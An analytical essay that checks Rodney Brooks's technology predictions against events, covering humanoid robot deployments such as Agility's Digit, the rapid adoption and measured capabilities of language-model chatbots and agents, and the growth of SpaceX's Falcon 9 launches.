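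A falling humanoid robot releases as much energy as a falling adult of the same size and weight. The extra danger comes from its stiff metal limbs and the energy its motors have put into them. An emergency stop on an industrial robot cuts the power, but a balancing robot may fall over without power. Brooks advises people to stay three metres from any full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect regulators to allow these robots to share space with people until somebody invents a safer way for them to walk.

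### Hurst's reply

In January 2026 Brooks listed twelve things a person would have to accept to believe the promises of many humanoid companies. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of Agility Robotics, answered them one by one for Digit, his company's two-legged warehouse robot, and Brooks published the answers in full. Digit mostly carries totes, the plastic bins that warehouses use.

| Brooks on humanoid makers | Hurst on Digit |
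|---|---|
| 1. Their robots have done no practical work | It has moved over 140,000 totes under a paid contract |
| 2. They grasp slowly, usually with a pinch | It grips and lifts 25 kg totes, without dexterous hands |
| 3. They promise human-like dexterity | Agility doesn't promise this any time soon |
| 4. Live handling is always teleoperated | It works autonomously on stage, at trade shows and for customers |
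| 5. Plans for homes rely on teleoperation | Humanoids won't enter homes for a decade or more |
| 6. Walking robots are unsafe to be near | It will stop and sit down before anyone can touch it |
| 7. They can't get up after a fall | It can |
| 8. Their batteries last minutes | It runs for 90 to 120 minutes of heavy work, or 4 hours of lighter work |
| 9. They can't recharge themselves | It uses its own charging dock |
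| 10. They can't physically support people | Agreed |
| 11. They will soon do most human jobs | Agility adds one task at a time |
| 12. They will spread faster than any earlier technology | Agility's managers have deployed robots before and are "being real" |

Hurst answers points 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 well. He only partly answers point 2, since Brooks's complaint was about hands. The 25 kilograms he gives is also well above the 15.8 kilograms that The Robot Report lists as the carrying capacity of Digit's fourth version. On the other six points, he agrees with Brooks or says that Agility never made the promise. On safety, he describes a plan that keeps people and moving robots apart.

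Brooks accepted that Digit doesn't belong with the hype he was attacking. Hurst's answers show that some of the twelve points were too sweeping, especially the one about live demonstrations. But they support Brooks on timing, because Agility, which has one of the longest records of paid humanoid work, also expects humanoids to take a decade or more to reach homes. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, disagrees with Brooks on a more basic point. He told the Deccan Herald that a general-purpose robot doesn't need human-level dexterity to be valuable.

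### Humanoids at work in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that about 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. The other 30%, or roughly 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, compared with 16%, or about 3,000, in all of 2025. Not all of them do heavy labour. *The global humanoid robot index*, from HumanoidMegaHub, cites Counterpoint Research's finding that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

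Agility plans to go public, so it has had to publish its accounts. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. The company intends to rent out its next model for about $8,500 a month. At that price, $1.8 million would rent fewer than 18 robots for a year. Its robot Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but the market-research blog New Market Pitch, in *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), could verify heavy daily use at only two of them.

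At Schaeffler, a maker of car parts, Digit moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy, according to the filing that Sellers cites. If that means 2% went wrong, there were about 500 failures, compared with at most 25 under Brooks's standard of 99.9%. This is real work for paying customers, but it's one simple task in a controlled area, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how often staff had to step in.

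Employers pay Agility about $500,000 just to try Digit out, so payment alone doesn't make something a deployment. Other well-known projects are also trials or plans. Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and then Figure retired them. The warehouse company GXO may take up to 1,000 humanoids from Apptronik over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla has started building its Optimus humanoid on a production line and expects to sell it to other companies from around the end of 2027.

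Home robots are further behind. NEO is on sale for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The buyer is paying for skill that the operator supplies, unlike a Waymo passenger, whose car drives itself with advice from remote staff.

### Machines that do less

The robots that Brooks did get into regular use, such as the floor-cleaning Roomba, were meant to do much less than a humanoid. Even so, most of the work came after the research. When a graduate student asked him for advice about starting a robot company, Brooks told him to imagine a sheet of graph paper, the Deccan Herald reports. "You just colored in one square," he said of the student's dissertation. The other squares stood for reliability, manufacturing and deployment. Chinese competitors that navigate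 by laser later overtook the Roomba.

Rethink's Baxter and Sawyer had arms and a torso but no legs, so they couldn't fall on anyone. When the power went off, their motors acted as brakes and kept the arms from dropping quickly. Brooks writes that one Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down in late 2025, which is more than half the combined total for all the Digits at Agility's customer sites. Although the robots were dependable, they never caught on widely with manufacturers. Industry observers told the Deccan Herald that the safety mechanism made them imprecise, while Brooks thinks they were too different from what buyers were used to.

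Suction grippers have done better. A soft cup bends to fit whatever it touches and the vacuum holds the object, so the robot needs little skill beyond choosing where to place the cup. Brooks thinks cameras alone might be enough to train one. Packaging companies also helped by choosing plastic bags that suction wouldn't tear. The gripper and the package changed to suit each other, whereas the sales pitch for humanoids is that nothing around them will have to change.

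Brooks predicts that within fifteen years successful humanoids will have wheels and either simple two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and that people will still call them humanoids. If so, both he and the companies could claim to have been right. His forecast that the dexterity of deployed robots will stay "pathetic" until 2036 needs a firmer test, and Holson has proposed one made up of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot has to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button, and in another it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

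## Language models and the Falcon 9 rocket

Driving and robot hands mostly fit Brooks's view that deployment is slow, but large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, fit it much less well. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, more than a billion people a week were using it. The Falcon 9 rocket also surprised Brooks, although he had rated reusable rockets as one of the easier ideas of 2018.

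### Brooks's forecasts about language models

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said that papers about it already existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A month later, in *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) told his readers to calm down. He wrote that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo" by thinking it had changed everything. He compared ChatGPT to a generator of dreams, which sometimes contain an insight and sometimes make no sense. He thought language models "may find a niche", but that their novelty would wear off as people struggled to build large, dependable systems with them.

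One reader who had tested ChatGPT rigorously thought Brooks underrated it. ChatGPT failed some simple logic problems, but it worked out how to get a ring out of a storm drain with string and a paper clip.

A year later Brooks judged that language models were the next big thing and marked his 2018 forecast as accurate. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had come out in June 2017. He admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

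The ruling is generous by the standard Brooks used in January 2022. He had seen two or three candidates by then, but noted that they all came out of deep learning, so there was "still no completely new" big thing. Language models come out of deep learning too, so by that standard the forecast would still be open.

Brooks's January 2023 warning described fairly what ChatGPT could do then, but it poorly predicted how many people would use it. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted him as saying that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years after that, no such collapse has happened.

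In January 2026 Brooks scored one of his own forecasts as too optimistic. He had expected a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns to be in use by 2025. In January 2024 he thought half of this had happened, since people could talk aloud to ChatGPT and it didn't repeat itself, but its only changeable memory was the text of the current conversation. When he scored the forecast in 2026, he said such an agent would need a separate memory for events and probably a model that keeps updating.

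That judgment seems harsh, because OpenAI had by then let ChatGPT save facts about its users and draw on their earlier conversations. Brooks now wanted an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", much more than he asked for in 2018. The stricter definition hurt his score here, although a stricter definition had helped it when he judged driverless taxis.

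### Boxing the models in

Brooks first used ChatGPT while adapting a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, to Apple's M1 chips. Apple's security measures had blocked his old way of running freshly compiled code. ChatGPT gave him library calls to use, with their arguments, and the names looked just like real Apple ones. But the linker, the tool that connects a program to its libraries, reported that the calls didn't exist, and when he asked ChatGPT for the documentation, it apologised.

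Brooks says this happens because a language model produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate. This is also why lawyers have filed briefs with invented precedents. He thinks more training won't necessarily help, but "boxing things in" will. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (April 2025), he predicted that useful language models would be able to explain which data led to which outputs, and that companies would compete over the mechanisms that keep the models under control.

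His main example is coding. In January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had evolved rapidly over the previous year or so and had made "real progress" in a field he called high impact but narrow. He wrote that they no longer gave programmers the kind of trouble ChatGPT had given him.

His compiler story suggests why coding improved early. The linker flagged the invented calls at once. A coding agent that can run the linker itself will get the same error and can try something else before the programmer notices. Legal citations take longer to check because a lawyer has to look up every precedent.

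The software developer Willison (2026) credited improvements in the models themselves. He wrote in the same month that two models released late in 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder coding problems. These improvements and the controls that Brooks credited probably both contributed, because a useful error message only helps if the model can act on it.

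This forecast will be difficult to score in 2036. Almost every commercial language model already has some controls around it, so the part about controls is almost certain to come true. The part about explanations is harder to meet. Brooks cites the links that Google's Gemini adds to its answers, but a link to a web page that supports an answer doesn't show which training data produced the answer.

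### Does software take twenty years?

Brooks argues that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though copying it costs almost nothing. Some businesses wait to see how others get on, and some don't want to change how they work. His main example is the Unix operating system, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became dominant. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Today Linux runs most back-end systems and billions of phones.

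In 2018 Brooks gave another example, the internet's addressing system. The original version, IPv4, has room for about four billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers knew this wouldn't be enough. They had defined a replacement, IPv6, by 1996. In 2014, 99% of traffic still used the old version, and at the end of 2017 the share on IPv6 ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the type of traffic. Network operators had found ways to fit more devices into the old system. Brooks says that, going by his own rules of thumb, he would have predicted IPv6 everywhere by about 2010.

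He also traces neural networks from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, through the version that became standard in 1960, to deep learning, which overtook older methods of labelling images in 2012, and language models, which took another decade.

These examples measure different things. The table lists them alongside two consumer products, using the comparison in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

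| Example | Period | Years | What happened over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1943–2012 | 69 | Research led to a convincing result |
| Unix and Linux | 1969–2012 | 43 | A competitor accepted the technology |
| Linux alone | 1991–2012 | 21 | A competitor accepted the technology |
| IPv6 | 1996–2017 | 21, unfinished | A new system partly replaced one that still worked |
| Facebook | 2004–2012 | 8.5 | A billion people began using it |
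| ChatGPT | 2022–2026 | Under 4 | A billion people began using it |

The neural-network case is about research, so it can't show how fast finished software spreads. Microsoft sold a rival to Linux and had every reason to hold out, so 2012 is a very late end point. IPv6 is a fair example of slow replacement, but an unusually slow one, because each network gains little from switching until the others do.

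People could try ChatGPT by opening a web page on a computer or phone they already owned, without replacing anything. Facebook had spread the same way, also in far less than twenty years, so Brooks's figure was already wrong for this kind of software before language models arrived.

A reader of Brooks's August essay noted that cars took fifty years to become commonplace and suggested that cycles were getting shorter. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and answered that the reader had no reason to think so except wanting to be "alive at the golden time." He took the comment as proof of his point about people's will to believe.

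That argument is about the reader's motives and doesn't address the suggestion. People in all his examples did expect faster change than they got, but he chose those examples to show slow change. To find out how often the belief is a mistake, he would also need cases where people expected unusually fast adoption and were right, such as ChatGPT. Its speed shows that adoption cycles can be short, but not that they are getting shorter in general, because ChatGPT benefited from phones and networks that took decades to build.

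A better reply would be that Brooks's twenty years run from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption, and a chatbot that invents library calls isn't solidly engineered. But then a billion people adopted chatbots before the twenty years began. Brooks could also say that using a chatbot is different from rebuilding a business around one, which is what he had in mind when he wrote about companies waiting. That claim is still plausible, and counting users can't show whether it is true.

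### Use, ability and checking

In July 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025. By early November it had 1.2 billion, 200 million more than two months before, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). About 250 million of them used its voice features. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cites Bloomberg's report in December that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or about one user in twelve.

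Businesses have taken up AI widely too. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts adoption by companies at 88%. That figure doesn't measure how much of their work depends on AI. The same index found that AI agents failed about one in three attempts on structured tests.

Other results show how quickly the models are improving. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, covering a much wider range of work than coding. It counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, a sixteenfold increase.

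Brooks expects rapid improvement at this stage but warns people not to assume that deployment will be as fast. The index supports both points. A client who gave Fable 5.2 a hundred such projects would get about 59 that fell short, and would have to inspect all hundred to find them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how much the company's agents help its own researchers, who should be better than most people at using them. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Longer tasks need more help. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's September report,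 more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in, and that the report's success charts left out uncertain outcomes.

An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the person checks everything and redoes the failures from scratch, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is less than *T* whenever *pT* is greater than *c*.

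If a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's work takes half an hour, a 46% success rate cuts the expected time to 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, saving about 53 minutes. At a 25% success rate, the agent saves only 15 minutes with half an hour of checking and wastes 15 minutes with an hour of checking. These checking times are made up, and the calculation holds only if the person catches every failure. Users who notice a bad answer lose only a little time, which helps explain why people adopted language models long before the models reached anything like the 99.9% that Brooks demands of robots.

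Large numbers of paying customers use ChatGPT, and they correct its failures themselves, without OpenAI stepping in. In 2023 Brooks wrote that people would have to keep their "hands on the information space steering wheel at all times". They still have to for most of the work in these tests, although the share that needs correcting is falling fast.

### Falcon 9

Brooks made no forecast about Falcon 9 in 2018, when SpaceX had launched it 46 times in eight years. By January 2026 the total was 582. He called the growth phenomenal and said he certainly hadn't foreseen it. SpaceX was launching more than three a week, and a typical booster, the first stage, which lands after launch, flew over 20 times.

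Brooks gives the growth rate of Falcon 9 launches as 38% a year, but that is roughly the growth rate of the cumulative total. Launches per year rose from 18 in 2017 to 165 in 2025, or about 32% a year, which is still extremely fast for a machine this complicated.

Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010 and had made only four flights by the end of 2012. SpaceX first recovered a booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. It launched 31 rockets in 2021, 61 in 2022 and 96 in 2023. Brooks concludes that rapid growth took about ten years to begin. That delay supports his view that deployment needs a long build-up, but it is much shorter than the twenty years or more he allows for hardware.

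His readiness rule, that an idea is close if most of it already operates at scale, explains part of this success. In 2018 Brooks listed earlier technology that reusable rockets could borrow. The German V-2 of the 1940s had powerful fuel pumps and used its own fuel to cool the engine. Rolls-Royce had built a jet-powered test rig that landed vertically in the 1950s, and astronauts had landed on the Moon with a rocket engine. The grid-shaped fins that steer a returning Falcon booster came from Soviet research in the 1950s. On that basis he correctly rated reusable rockets as "easy", meaning likely to work.

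The rule doesn't explain the high number of launches. About half of them carried SpaceX's own cargo, mostly satellites for Starlink, its internet service, so SpaceX had become its own biggest customer and didn't need to wait for outside demand to grow. Even without those flights, the rate rose from about six a year in the first eight years to roughly 30 in the next eight, so outside demand grew strongly too.

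Falcon Heavy, which is three Falcon 9 boosters strapped together, has flown 11 times, always successfully. Falcon 9 has flown about fifty times as often. Readiness can't explain the difference, because the two rockets use almost the same technology, but far fewer customers need a rocket as big as Falcon Heavy. It was also late, although almost all of it already existed. SpaceX announced it in 2011 and planned to fly it in 2013, but it first flew in 2018.

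Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, is harder to explain with Brooks's rule. It also burns liquid fuel and lands under its own power, and SpaceX now has more experience with reusable rockets than anyone else. Yet by January 2026 Starship had made 11 test flights without putting anything into orbit. Brooks blames conflicting design requirements, which his rule doesn't take into account.
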